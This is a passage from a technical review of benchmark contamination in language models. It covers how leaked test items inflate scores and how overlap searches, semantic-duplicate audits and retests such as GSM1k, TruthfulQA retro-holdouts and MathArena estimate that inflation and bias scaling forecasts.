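To check whether the experiments affected one another, the researchers briefly trained an existing checkpoint on the data from each and measured the outcomes of the others. They found no significant interactions among the experiments, but they did find some when they ran the same check on ordinary benchmarks. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised the score on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, by 6.2 points. A leak can therefore inflate the score on a benchmark whose own questions did not leak.

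When copies were spread over the whole training run, inflation was about 1 point for questions with 4 copies and 19 points for questions with 144 copies. The model's accuracy on held-out questions was about 55%, so the recall rates were roughly 0.02 and 0.42. The compute-optimal model of similar size in the earlier experiment had recall rates of 0.32 and 0.90. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in design and training text, but it suggests that heavy overtraining removes most of the benefit from a few copies and much less of the benefit from many. Inflation also grew with model size across four models of 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

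Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted another group of questions only between the first and second compute-optimal amounts of text, as in the earlier experiment. Most of the effect faded, but the difference for questions with 144 copies was still statistically significant after five further compute-optimal amounts of text. They conclude that the model might never entirely forget such intensive contamination.

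The evidence for this is not strong. The difference was also significant for questions with 4 copies but not for those with 12 or 36, a pattern that contamination doesn't explain. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start. If so, those initial differences could also explain part of the difference that remained at 144 copies.

### How the choice of training tokens biases a forecast

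The same leak can make a trend too steep or too flat, depending on how the developer sets the number of training tokens. The table shows how much inflation would add to the slope if the whole benchmark had leaked, calculated from the results of Bordt and colleagues.

| Series of models | Copies | Inflation at lowest compute (points) | Inflation at highest compute (points) | Change per tenfold increase in compute (points) |
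|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, all on 7 billion tokens | 4 | 5 | 20 | +13.5 |
| 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, compute-optimal | 4 | 5.9 | 15.6 | +4.3 |
| 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, compute-optimal | 144 | 54.2 | 43.3 | −4.9 |
| 124 million parameters, on 2 to 15 times the compute-optimal tokens | 12 | 18 | about 0 | about −21 |

Training every size on the same text gives the largest upward bias, because larger models have more capacity and see fewer tokens per parameter, so they forget less of the leaked data. Some real model families, such as Llama 3, resemble this case. Its training set of about 15 trillion tokens is roughly 94 times the compute-optimal number for the model with 8 billion parameters, 11 times for the one with 70 billion and twice for the one with 405 billion. The effect of a leak is therefore most likely to persist in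 the largest model, which would make scores within the family rise too steeply with scale.

A forecaster who compares models of one size trained on increasing amounts of text risks making the opposite error. Uncontaminated gains from overtraining can be small. According to Bordt and Pawelczyk, training the 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 4 trillion tokens instead of 210 billion raised its average over 16 benchmarks from 43.0% to 45.8%. If contamination had added 3 points to the first score and none to the second, the scores would have been almost equal, and the extra training text would have appeared to help very little.

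These calculations hold the number of copies constant, but a larger web crawl may contain more copies. If copies grew in proportion to training tokens in the compute-optimal series, 4 copies for the smallest model would mean about 11 for the second smallest and 52 for the largest. Judging by the nearest levels that Bordt and colleagues tested, inflation would then be 6 points for the smallest model, about 25 for the second smallest and at least 40 for the largest. This would raise the slope by about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, instead of 4.3. A forecaster who knows only the tokens per parameter can't tell which of these biases applies.

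### Leaks that later data may not erase

Overtraining weakens the effect of leaked text only if enough new text follows it. Most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so weight decay removes very little of the last updates. Those updates are also smaller, which partly offsets the advantage of coming late. In the Hubble models of Wei and colleagues, the late position mattered more than the smaller updates. Bordt and Pawelczyk similarly found that identifiable noise added to some training texts was easier to detect in texts the model had seen later.

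A leak in post-training comes even later, and the model usually has less training left to forget it. Judging from the batch sizes and the stretched curves, OLMo-7B trained on more than 80 billion tokens before it lost 87% of its gain from four copies of the test data. Post-training normally uses far fewer tokens. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on reasoning models, about 5 of 9 points of inflation remained after reinforcement learning on clean problems.

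Fine-tuning can also change how much of a leak's effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their heavily contaminated models had a higher test loss after fine-tuning on the MATH training set, and they suggest that a fall in test scores after fine-tuning may be a sign of decontamination. They also cite a 2025 study by Kocyigit in which fine-tuning on the training set instead improved test performance. The contamination in that study came from continued pretraining, closer to the fine-tuning stage. This may explain the different results, but timing was not the only difference between the studies. A falling score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten the test items, and a stable or rising score does not show that its training data was clean.

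## Searches of training corpora for test items

Developers who still have a model's training corpus can search it for a benchmark's questions, sort the benchmark into contaminated and clean items, and compare the model's scores on the two groups. Few can afford the alternative of training a large model twice, with and without the questions. OpenAI ran this kind of search for GPT-3 in 2020, and many later model reports describe similar audits. Outsiders who can't search the corpus have to use detectors such as Min-K% instead.

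### How an overlap search works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and n-gram overlap means that a test item and the training corpus share such a run. The 17-word question "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls remain?" contains ten 8-grams (words 1 to 8, words 2 to 9 and so on) and five 13-grams. The table shows what a search that ignores capitals and punctuation would find in three training texts.

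| Training text | Longest shared run | n = 8 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and drives them to the market." | 10 words | Match | No match |
| "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, then sells 30 rolls. How many rolls remain? Answer: 18." | 9 words | Match | No match |
| "Customers buy thirty rolls out of four trays of a dozen. What does the baker have left? Eighteen." | 1 word | No match | No match |

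With n = 8, the search wrongly flags the first text, which contains no information about the answer. With n = 13, it misses the second text, which contains the answer, because one word has changed. Neither setting finds the paraphrase.

After the search, the auditor calculates the estimated performance gain (EPG), which is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items judged clean. Suppose the search flags 300 of 1,000 questions, and the model gets 80% of the flagged questions and 60% of the others right. The overall score is 66%, so the EPG is 6 points. In general,

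EPG = share flagged × (score on flagged items − score on clean items).

### GPT-3 and the audits that followed

OpenAI tried to remove benchmark text from GPT-3's corpus before training. Its filter cut out 13-word runs shared with a benchmark, along with the surrounding text, but a bug made it fail on long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much, so Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, measured the effect of the remaining overlap. They flagged any question that shared at least one run of n words with the corpus, choosing n for each benchmark according to the length of its shorter questions. For most tasks, n was between 8 and 13.

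"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of its benchmarks as possibly contaminated. Most scores hardly changed when GPT-3 was scored only on the questions that weren't flagged, so the paper concluded that either the search had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect.

Where the scores did change, the reason was often something other than memorization. Brown and colleagues flagged 93% of DROP, a reading test that supplies a passage with each question, but the matching documents contained only the passages, not the questions or answers. GPT-3 still scored 7 points lower on the remaining 638 questions than on the whole test, probably because those questions were of a different kind. In the word-scrambling tasks, many flagged items were trivial, such as unscrambling "kayak" into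 "kayak". On one of these tasks, the model got 76% of the flagged items right and 37% of the others, which gives an EPG of almost 3 points without any memorized answers.

PIQA's results were harder to interpret. The dataset included text copied from web pages in GPT-3's corpus, and the model scored 89.9% on the flagged questions and 79.3% on the clean ones. A model 25 times smaller had a similar drop on the clean questions, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the copied questions were easier, although they could not prove it. All sizes of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so the small model had far more tokens per parameter and should have retained less of any leak. The similar drop therefore makes their explanation more likely. It also means that the 3-point EPG would not have distorted the trend between the two sizes.

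Google's developers used a stricter rule for PaLM in 2022, counting a question as contaminated only if more than 70% of its n-grams occurred in the corpus. One stock phrase in a long question was no longer enough to flag it. They also compared scores on the clean questions with scores on the full benchmark at different model sizes. Singh and colleagues, who later surveyed such audits, put the estimated gains from contamination on ten benchmarks at −0.6 to 4.4 points for the PaLM model with 8 billion parameters and −5.8 to 3.5 points for the largest one. These ranges provide no evidence that the larger model benefited more.

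For Llama 2, Meta allowed up to four mismatched tokens within a matching run. The estimated gains on HellaSwag and MMLU were about 1 to 3 points at both 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the survey lists no gain on five other benchmarks, including HumanEval. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for three random 50-character strings from each question. This method would miss the second training text in the table, because every 50-character string in the baker question includes the changed word. For Llama 3, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* lists exact matching as the only disclosed method of removing test items.

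The share of documents flagged as contaminated can depend heavily on the rule used. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, applied several rules to one training corpus and counted the documents that overlapped with SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. A version of the Llama 2 rule flagged 76% of the documents when it required 70% overlap and 43% when it required 80%. Versions of the PaLM rule flagged less than 0.1%. A contaminated share therefore means very little to readers unless the developer also reports the exact rule.

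Most developers found small effects. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023) summarizes five such studies, in which scores on the clean questions were sometimes slightly lower and sometimes slightly higher than on the full benchmark. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on selecting training data, similarly found that a 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same on most full tests, including MMLU, as on the questions with less than 20% of their tokens in the corpus. These findings would be reassuring if the searches had separated leaked questions from clean ones. A search that misses many leaks leaves them in the supposedly clean group, and one that wrongly flags many clean questions dilutes the contaminated group. Both errors push the EPG towards zero.

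### ConTAM and four measures of overlap

Singh and colleagues proposed choosing the search rule by its effect on scores. They assume that a good rule flags questions whose leakage helped the model, so it should produce a clear estimated performance gain (EPG). Their Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM) scores each question's contamination from 0 to 1, then tests different thresholds for calling a question contaminated.

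They compared four ways to calculate the contamination score. Suppose one web page contains the first nine words of the baker question and an unrelated page contains the last eight. The scores below use n = 8 and count each word as one token.

| Measure | What it calculates | Score for the baker question |
|---|---|---|
| Token-match | Share of tokens that lie in any matching run | 17/17 = 1.00 |
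| N-gram-match | Share of the question's n-grams that match | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Token-extend | Share of tokens in matching runs, which may continue past a few mismatches | 17/17 = 1.00 |
| Longest-match | Share of tokens in the single longest run | 9/17 = 0.53 |

Token-match and token-extend count the question as fully contaminated, although neither page contains more than about half of it. Singh and colleagues introduced a measure, longest-match, that does not add up fragments from different documents.

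At a threshold of 0, any question with a matching run counts as contaminated. That is too broad for school arithmetic, where stock phrases such as "a mosaic with chips of" match by chance. As the threshold rises, more questions move to the clean group, until at 1 all of them are there. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest

z = EPG / (σ / √N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's results on the whole benchmark and N is the number of clean questions. For a model that gets half of the questions right, σ is 50 points. An EPG of 5 points then gives z = 2 if 400 questions are clean, but only z = 1 if 100 are. This favours thresholds that leave a large clean group. They also plotted the EPG against the share of questions flagged, to see whether a looser threshold added questions that helped the model or only false alarms.

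The study covered 13 benchmarks, four Llama 1 models (7 billion to 65 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (1.4 billion to 12 billion). With longest-match, 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark had a statistically significant EPG, compared with 33 to 37 with the other measures. Only longest-match gave a significant EPG on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No measure gave one on COPA, Social IQa or DM Contest, a set of programming problems.

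Short runs of matching tokens worked best. On PIQA, for the largest Llama model, 68% of the questions had a contamination score above zero with n = 8, compared with 34% with n = 10, and the additional questions raised the EPG. Requiring a match to occur several times in the corpus also excluded questions on which contamination appeared to help the model. Allowing mismatched tokens made almost no difference because it hardly changed the ranking of the questions by contamination.

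With the best measure and threshold for each benchmark, the estimated gains from contamination were far larger than those in most model reports. For the 65-billion-parameter Llama model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval, 25 on Big Bench Hard (a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench), and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the smaller Pythia models, the gains were roughly 2 to 8 points.

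Of the two largest estimates, the one for Big Bench Hard has stronger statistical support, with an average z-score under longest-match of 12.1, compared with only 2.6 for HumanEval, which has 164 problems. However, Big Bench Hard's tasks range from evaluating logical expressions to sorting words, so if the matches were concentrated in the easier tasks, part of the 25 points would reflect differences in task difficulty rather than contamination.

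### Estimated gains at different model sizes

In about half of the combinations of model family and benchmark, larger models had a higher EPG at the same share of flagged questions. For Llama 1, this was true of harder benchmarks such as MATH. On TriviaQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, larger Llama models gained less, probably because their scores were already high. Singh and colleagues also list HellaSwag and PIQA among the benchmarks where size had virtually no effect, so the decline on those two must have been slight. Among the weaker Pythia models, larger ones gained more on TriviaQA and HellaSwag.

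On some benchmarks, such as GSM8K, larger Llama models also appeared to benefit from questions with lower contamination scores. One of these questions was how many wheels remain after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match in the corpus was little more than "cars and 73 motorcycles". The models with 33 billion and 65 billion parameters answered correctly, and the two smaller ones did not. Singh and colleagues think this match probably helped the larger models, though they caution against drawing conclusions from single questions. The simpler explanation is that the larger models were better at arithmetic.

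### Difficulty can imitate memorization

EPG can be split into two parts. Let f be the share of leaked questions, m the recall rate, h the clean score on the leaked questions and k the score on the others. If the search flags exactly the leaked questions, then

EPG = f · m · (1 − h) + f · (h − k).

The first part is the inflation, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the two groups, which has nothing to do with memorization. The second part usually changes with a model's ability, so it can also change the slope. In the invented example below, the search flags the easier half of a benchmark and no model has memorized anything.

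| Model | Score on flagged half | Score on clean half | Whole benchmark | EPG (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 4% | 7% | 3 |
| Medium | 70% | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| Large | 98% | 90% | 94% | 4 |

A weak model fails on both the easy and hard halves, a better one solves mostly the easy half, and a very good one solves almost everything, so the estimated performance gain (EPG) rises and then falls as models improve. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern, with gains that grew with model size on hard benchmarks and shrank on easy ones. Their size effect could therefore come from memorization, difficulty or both. The planted-item experiments are better evidence that larger models gain more from leaks, because the researchers chose the leaked questions at random.

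Singh and colleagues' method of choosing thresholds adds an upward bias. If an auditor tries 20 independent thresholds on a benchmark with no contamination effect, and each has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant gain, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Real thresholds overlap heavily, so the true chance is lower, and luck can't explain a z-score of 12. But it could explain part of the results on benchmarks such as MBPP, where the average z-score was 2.3. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that a search through many unsuitable measures could favour one that flags easy questions, although they think such a measure is unlikely to do well across benchmarks.

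HellaSwag and PIQA are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, so a common phrase can also raise the score by making the right answer more probable, even if the question never leaked. Consistent with this, matches within the answers alone predicted higher scores better than matches anywhere in the question and answer.

Using a separate threshold for each model also makes a trend harder to correct. Subtracting the EPG from a model's score gives its score on the clean questions. With separate thresholds, those questions differ between models, so the corrected slope partly reflects how hard each model's clean questions are. A forecaster should use one fixed set of clean questions for all sizes, even if it isn't the best choice for any single model.

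An overlap search also stops being useful when it flags almost every question. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applied a rule close to GPT-3's to a corpus of 1.6 trillion tokens. Only 1.8% of DROP, a reading test, was clean, compared with 7% for GPT-3. On the first part of ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the clean share was 3.8%, compared with 80% for GPT-3. That leaves too few clean questions for a useful comparison, and they may be unusual. GPT-3 scored almost 10 points higher on the 38 clean questions of QuAC, another reading test, than on the whole benchmark, and contamination can't have lowered its score by that much. Searches of larger corpora are more likely to flag almost every question because there is more text that can match. The method may therefore fail for the newest models in a trend while it still works for the oldest.

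Training on benchmark text and measuring the gain avoids the problem of unequal groups. According to the survey by Singh and colleagues, Google's Gemini team fine-tuned two models on websites containing HellaSwag extracts, and scores rose by 4.9 points for Gemini Pro and 8.2 for the larger Gemini Ultra. This supports the idea that larger models gain more from benchmark text, and both models are far larger than those in most experiments. It doesn't show how much HellaSwag had inflated the original scores, because text usually has more effect at the end of training than early in pretraining.

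### Reworded duplicates in OLMo 3

A search for shared words can't find a rewritten question. *Soft Contamination* looked for rewritten test questions in the training data of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its corpus. The search covered a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from three post-training stages.

The researchers first used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For every test question, they selected up to 100 candidates per dataset from the most similar 0.1% of training texts. A language model then judged whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate, meaning a model that learned to solve it could also solve the test question. They checked its judgments against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The language model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates but missed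 up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate.

Every MBPP exercise and 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, had at least one semantic duplicate. The usual filters would have removed few of these duplicates. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. Combined, the methods that the researchers ran on each benchmark caught 11% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

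These figures depend on a very broad definition. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems were different but could be solved by the same algorithm. In one pair, the test problem is to find the largest difference between the numbers of zeros and ones in any part of a string, and the training problem is to find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. A student who solved the test problem with the algorithm from the training problem would have shown skill. Only about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs were contamination in the usual sense, meaning restatements, paraphrases or translations into another human or programming language, and most of the rest are closer to test-task training.

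Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. This supports Esposito and Zhang's claim that easy items leak more often, at least for programming problems and under this definition.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, in the data for OLMo 3's reinforcement learning. The developers have since corrected the error. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, which *Soft Contamination* attributes to the leaked puzzles. But the score had already risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, and the researchers found no copies in that stage's data, so ordinary improvement could explain the later, smaller rise.

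### Gains on questions the model has not seen

To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned OLMo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR, one of the benchmarks, consists of murder mysteries that a program builds from a logical structure. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

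| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, same logic in a new story | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworded | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, OLMo 3 improved as much on mysteries it had not seen as on those it had. *Soft Contamination* calls this shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that it does not extend to related benchmarks is weak. OLMo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark paired with MuSR, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there, and the benchmark paired with ZebraLogic tests science rather than logic. Training on reworded MBPP exercises did raise the HumanEval score, by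 slightly more than twice the standard error of the difference.

The MuSR gains probably came from learning how to solve this kind of mystery. OLMo 3 trained on worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote them, the score after training on exact copies fell from 87.1% to 82.5%, so the quality of the explanations mattered as well as which questions the model saw. As a comparison, the researchers trained on the corpus texts most similar to MuSR, which barely changed the score, but they had found no MuSR-like mysteries in the corpus. A better comparison would use newly generated mysteries, unrelated to any test item, with worked solutions by the same teacher model.

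In a second experiment, the researchers tried to use a realistic amount of contamination. They estimated from the OLMo 3 corpus that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP exercise. To apply that rate to MuSR, they made four reworded versions of each of 125 mysteries and mixed these 500 texts into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than models trained on clean data.

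This amount is less typical than it may seem, because the rate comes from simple programming exercises, and the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the parts of OLMo 3's data they searched. Duplicating 125 mysteries at once also made them 5% of the fine-tuning data. The contaminated and clean OLMo 3 models still performed equally well on unseen mysteries after five passes, and part of the later difference arose because the clean model got worse.

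Whether gains on unseen questions count as inflation depends on the comparison. If the clean score comes from a model trained without the duplicates, the whole gain of about 21 points on MuSR is inflation. Comparing only the seen and unseen halves, as most planted-item experiments do, would have shown 0.6 points of inflation on the seen half. Training on newly written mysteries would probably have raised the score about as much as the duplicates did, and nobody would call that a leak. It therefore makes more sense to treat most of the gain as test-task training and to reserve "inflation" for the part that depends on having seen particular questions.

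A forecaster still has to account for both. A trend that includes the 21 points may correctly predict MuSR scores while overstating how well future models will reason about anything else. An n-gram audit would miss the problem even if it flagged exactly the right half of the benchmark, because the scores on the seen and unseen halves were 87.9% and 87.3%, which gives an EPG of only 0.3 points. These experiments can't show whether such gains would change the slope of a trend across model sizes, because all the models had between 7 billion and 9 billion parameters.

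## Retests on new or held-out questions

Outsiders without access to a model's training data can estimate inflation by writing new questions that match a public benchmark in style and difficulty, then comparing the model's scores on the two sets. If a model gets 80% of the public questions right and 72% of equally hard new ones, contamination has probably inflated its public score by about 8 points. A retest also detects the effect of leaked paraphrases, which an overlap search misses. But it can't detect the effect of practice on the benchmark's format, because such practice raises both scores. For example, OLMo 3 gained about 21 points on murder mysteries it had not seen, and a retest on freshly generated ones would probably not reveal that gain.

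### Comparing the gaps of two models

New questions may simply be harder than the old ones. For any one model,

gap = inflation + d,

where the gap is the public score minus the new score, and d is the number of points the model would lose on the new questions without any contamination. One model's gap can't separate inflation from difficulty, but a comparison between models can help. Suppose models A and B both score 80% on the public test, while A scores 70% on the new test and B scores 77%. If the new questions are harder by the same amount for both, A's inflation is 7 points larger than B's, whatever that amount is. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It does not show whether B's score is inflated as well.

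The method assumes that d is the same for both models, which is only plausible if they are about equally able. If scores follow an S-curve, a slight increase in difficulty that lowers a weaker model's score from 50% to 38% lowers a stronger model's only from 95% to 92%. Harder retest questions would then produce gaps of 12 and 3 points with no contamination in either model. A forecaster could mistake this pattern for inflation that shrinks as models grow.

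### GSM1k and school arithmetic

The best-known retest uses GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K and commissioned by the data company Scale AI. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used it to retest more than 60 models. Human annotators looked at three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new problem with the same number. Other annotators then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team discarded another 170 so that the answers would be similar in size to GSM8K's, since language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

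People could hardly tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set was no harder for them. Two models older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either, so its result is uninformative.

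Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 points, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. Almost all the models in the Phi and Mistral families also did worse on the new problems. The table shows the drop in points for the smallest and largest tested models of six families. The standard prompt includes five solved problems from GSM8K's training set, and the alternative prompt uses eight from elsewhere.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Smaller model, standard prompt | Larger model, standard prompt | Smaller model, alternative prompt | Larger model, alternative prompt |
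|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Chat | 6 and 34 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Xwin-Math | 7 and 70 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 70 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| Gemma | 2 and 7 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| CodeLlama | 7 and 70 | −0.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

With both prompts, the drop shrinks with model size in the same four families and grows in the same two. This consistency is mildly reassuring, because changing the prompt shifts some of the drops by more than 4 points. However, the difference between a small and a large model's drop has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so none of these size effects is statistically significant on its own.

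Zhang and colleagues did not fit a trend to their scores, but the scores allow a rough comparison of how performance rises with scale on GSM8K and GSM1k. Between the Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the GSM8K score rises by 33 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the GSM1k score by 38. GSM8K therefore slightly understates the gain from scale in this family. It overstates the gain in the Gemma family, where the score rises by 33.4 points on GSM8K and 30.6 on GSM1k between the two models.

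The forgetting experiments suggest the opposite of the Llama 3 result, since the 70-billion-parameter model had far fewer training tokens per parameter and should have retained more of any leaked data. Part of the explanation is that the smaller model missed 55% of the new problems and the larger one only 19%, so memorized answers could help the smaller model much more. The drops in accuracy equal about 10% and 6% of those misses, a difference well within the margin of error.

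Leading models of the time had almost no drop. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k, and Claude 3 Opus scored 2 points higher on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either these models' developers cleaned their data more carefully or strong models can solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. They favour the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. A model that solves 93% of new problems can gain at most 7 points from memory, so a small gap does not show that its training data was clean.

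The retest changed at least one ranking. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 56.6% on GSM8K, just above the 55.2% of Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. On GSM1k, Llama 2 70B scored higher, with 54.4% to Phi-2's 50.4%. With the alternative prompt, though, Llama 2 70B scored higher on both sets.

### Whether memorization explains the drops

If memorization caused the drops, models with larger drops should also assign higher probability to the text of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per character that each model gave to the test set, and found a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract labels this figure r², but the analysis treats it as the correlation itself. Its square is 0.13, so the relationship is weak.

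One exception was Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained with a reward for correct reasoning steps, which had one of the largest drops but gave GSM8K a fairly low probability. The Llemma models were also exceptions. They gave GSM8K a high probability and had almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few of its problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably not the whole explanation. Developers may also have collected training data that resembles GSM8K, or chosen the version of a model that scored highest on it.

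Choosing the model version that scores best on a benchmark can produce a gap between its scores on old and new questions, even without a leak. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each able to solve 80% of problems like those in GSM8K. On a test the size of GSM8K, the best-scoring version would get about 82% if the versions' errors were independent, but about 80% on new questions.

The published size of the effect has also changed. The current version of the GSM1k paper gives a maximum drop of 8 points, while *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) cites the paper for drops of up to 13%. Forecasts corrected using GSM1k should use the figures in the current tables.

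### A stricter test of matching questions

Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions for TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. They accepted the new set, which they call a retro-holdout, only when four statistical tests found no difference between it and the original:

- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release had to score about the same on both sets.
- A language model trained to tell the two sets apart had to do no better than chance.
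- The questions in each set had to be about equally similar to one another in meaning.
- People who saw two original questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one.

A retest of TruthfulQA on new questions covered only one category, common misconceptions, and left out the questions that the benchmark's creators had kept because a version of GPT-3 got them wrong. Without access to that version of GPT-3, nobody can select new questions in the same way. This problem affects any benchmark whose creators filtered the questions by testing a model. Its questions are unusually hard for that model, and perhaps for similar ones, so an unfiltered new set would be too easy.

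Of the 20 models tested, some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5 had reproduced a hidden answer option word for word in 10% of cases, GPT-4 in 12% and Mistral 7B in 15%, so the model that recited the most had the smallest gap. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with recitation being a poor measure of score inflation.

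The evidence that the two sets are equally hard is weaker than the four tests suggest. A test may find no difference because it has too little data. For one of the three older models, the estimated difference in difficulty was 3.3 points with an uncertainty of 8 points, which would be enough to hide much of the typical gap. The estimate for another, GPT-NeoX-20B, was much more precise, at 1.3 points with an uncertainty of 2.8. But the older models were much weaker than GPT-4, and two tests can be equally hard for a weak model but not for a strong one. Haimes and colleagues give the example of a primary school pupil, who would score about the same on a secondary school mathematics test as on a university one.

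GPT-4 had a large gap between its public and retest scores on TruthfulQA but none on GSM8K. A plausible reason is that a strong model can work out an arithmetic answer it has never seen but can't easily work out whether a popular belief is false. If so, contamination should distort trends on factual benchmarks for longer than trends on reasoning benchmarks. However, Haimes and colleagues measured only score levels in the TruthfulQA retest and did not estimate how the gap changes with model size or fit a corrected trend.

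They also applied their tests to 50 published GSM1k problems and found that software could distinguish them slightly from GSM8K problems. This does not show that GSM1k is harder. Zhang and colleagues have since corrected their published list, which had included some problems from a draft of the set, so the comparison may not apply to the final version.

### Newly set competition problems

Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, and their organisers already check that the problems are original. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new competitions within hours or days of each event. It also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition for American high school students, and of HMMT, a less prominent university-run tournament.

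Balunovic and colleagues used human results to adjust for differences in difficulty between the 2024 and 2025 contests. A model that matches the top 10% of contestants in 2025 should also match the top 10% in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this rule predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT. They attribute this to HMMT being less well known, which makes developers less likely to include its problems in training data.

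Each edition of AIME has only 30 problems, so scores depend heavily on which problems are chosen. A model that can solve half of all such problems would typically score about 9 points above or below 50% on a given set of 30. Balunovic and colleagues report narrower confidence intervals because they had each model answer every problem four times and treated all 120 answers as independent. But repeated attempts at the same 30 problems don't test whether those problems are typical. The excess of 10 to 20 points across many models could therefore come partly from 2024 problems that suited language models better than they suited people. That explanation is much weaker for QwQ-Preview-32B, whose excess was at least 20 points larger than that of most other models on the same problems.

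Newly set problems may also resemble older ones. An online search found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and of 1 problem in HMMT 2025. Most of these problems were easy, and Balunovic and colleagues say they did not affect the overall results. Any effect would have raised the 2025 scores and so made the estimated contamination of AIME 2024 too low.

The comparison changes the level of many AIME 2024 scores and probably the ranking of QwQ-Preview-32B, but the recent progress in mathematics remains. Models released before September 2024 scored less than 10% on HMMT 2025, while the best models of 2025 scored above 90%. HMMT took place in February 2025, so GPT-5 and other later models could have trained on its problems, but reasoning models released before the competition also did much better than earlier models. Balunovic and colleagues plot scores against release dates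 but do not fit a corrected trend.

A forecaster who wants a clean trend over several years needs a new competition for each group of models and a way to put the competitions on a common scale. Human results can provide that scale only while people and models find the same problems hard.

### Qwen2.5 and the gains from random rewards

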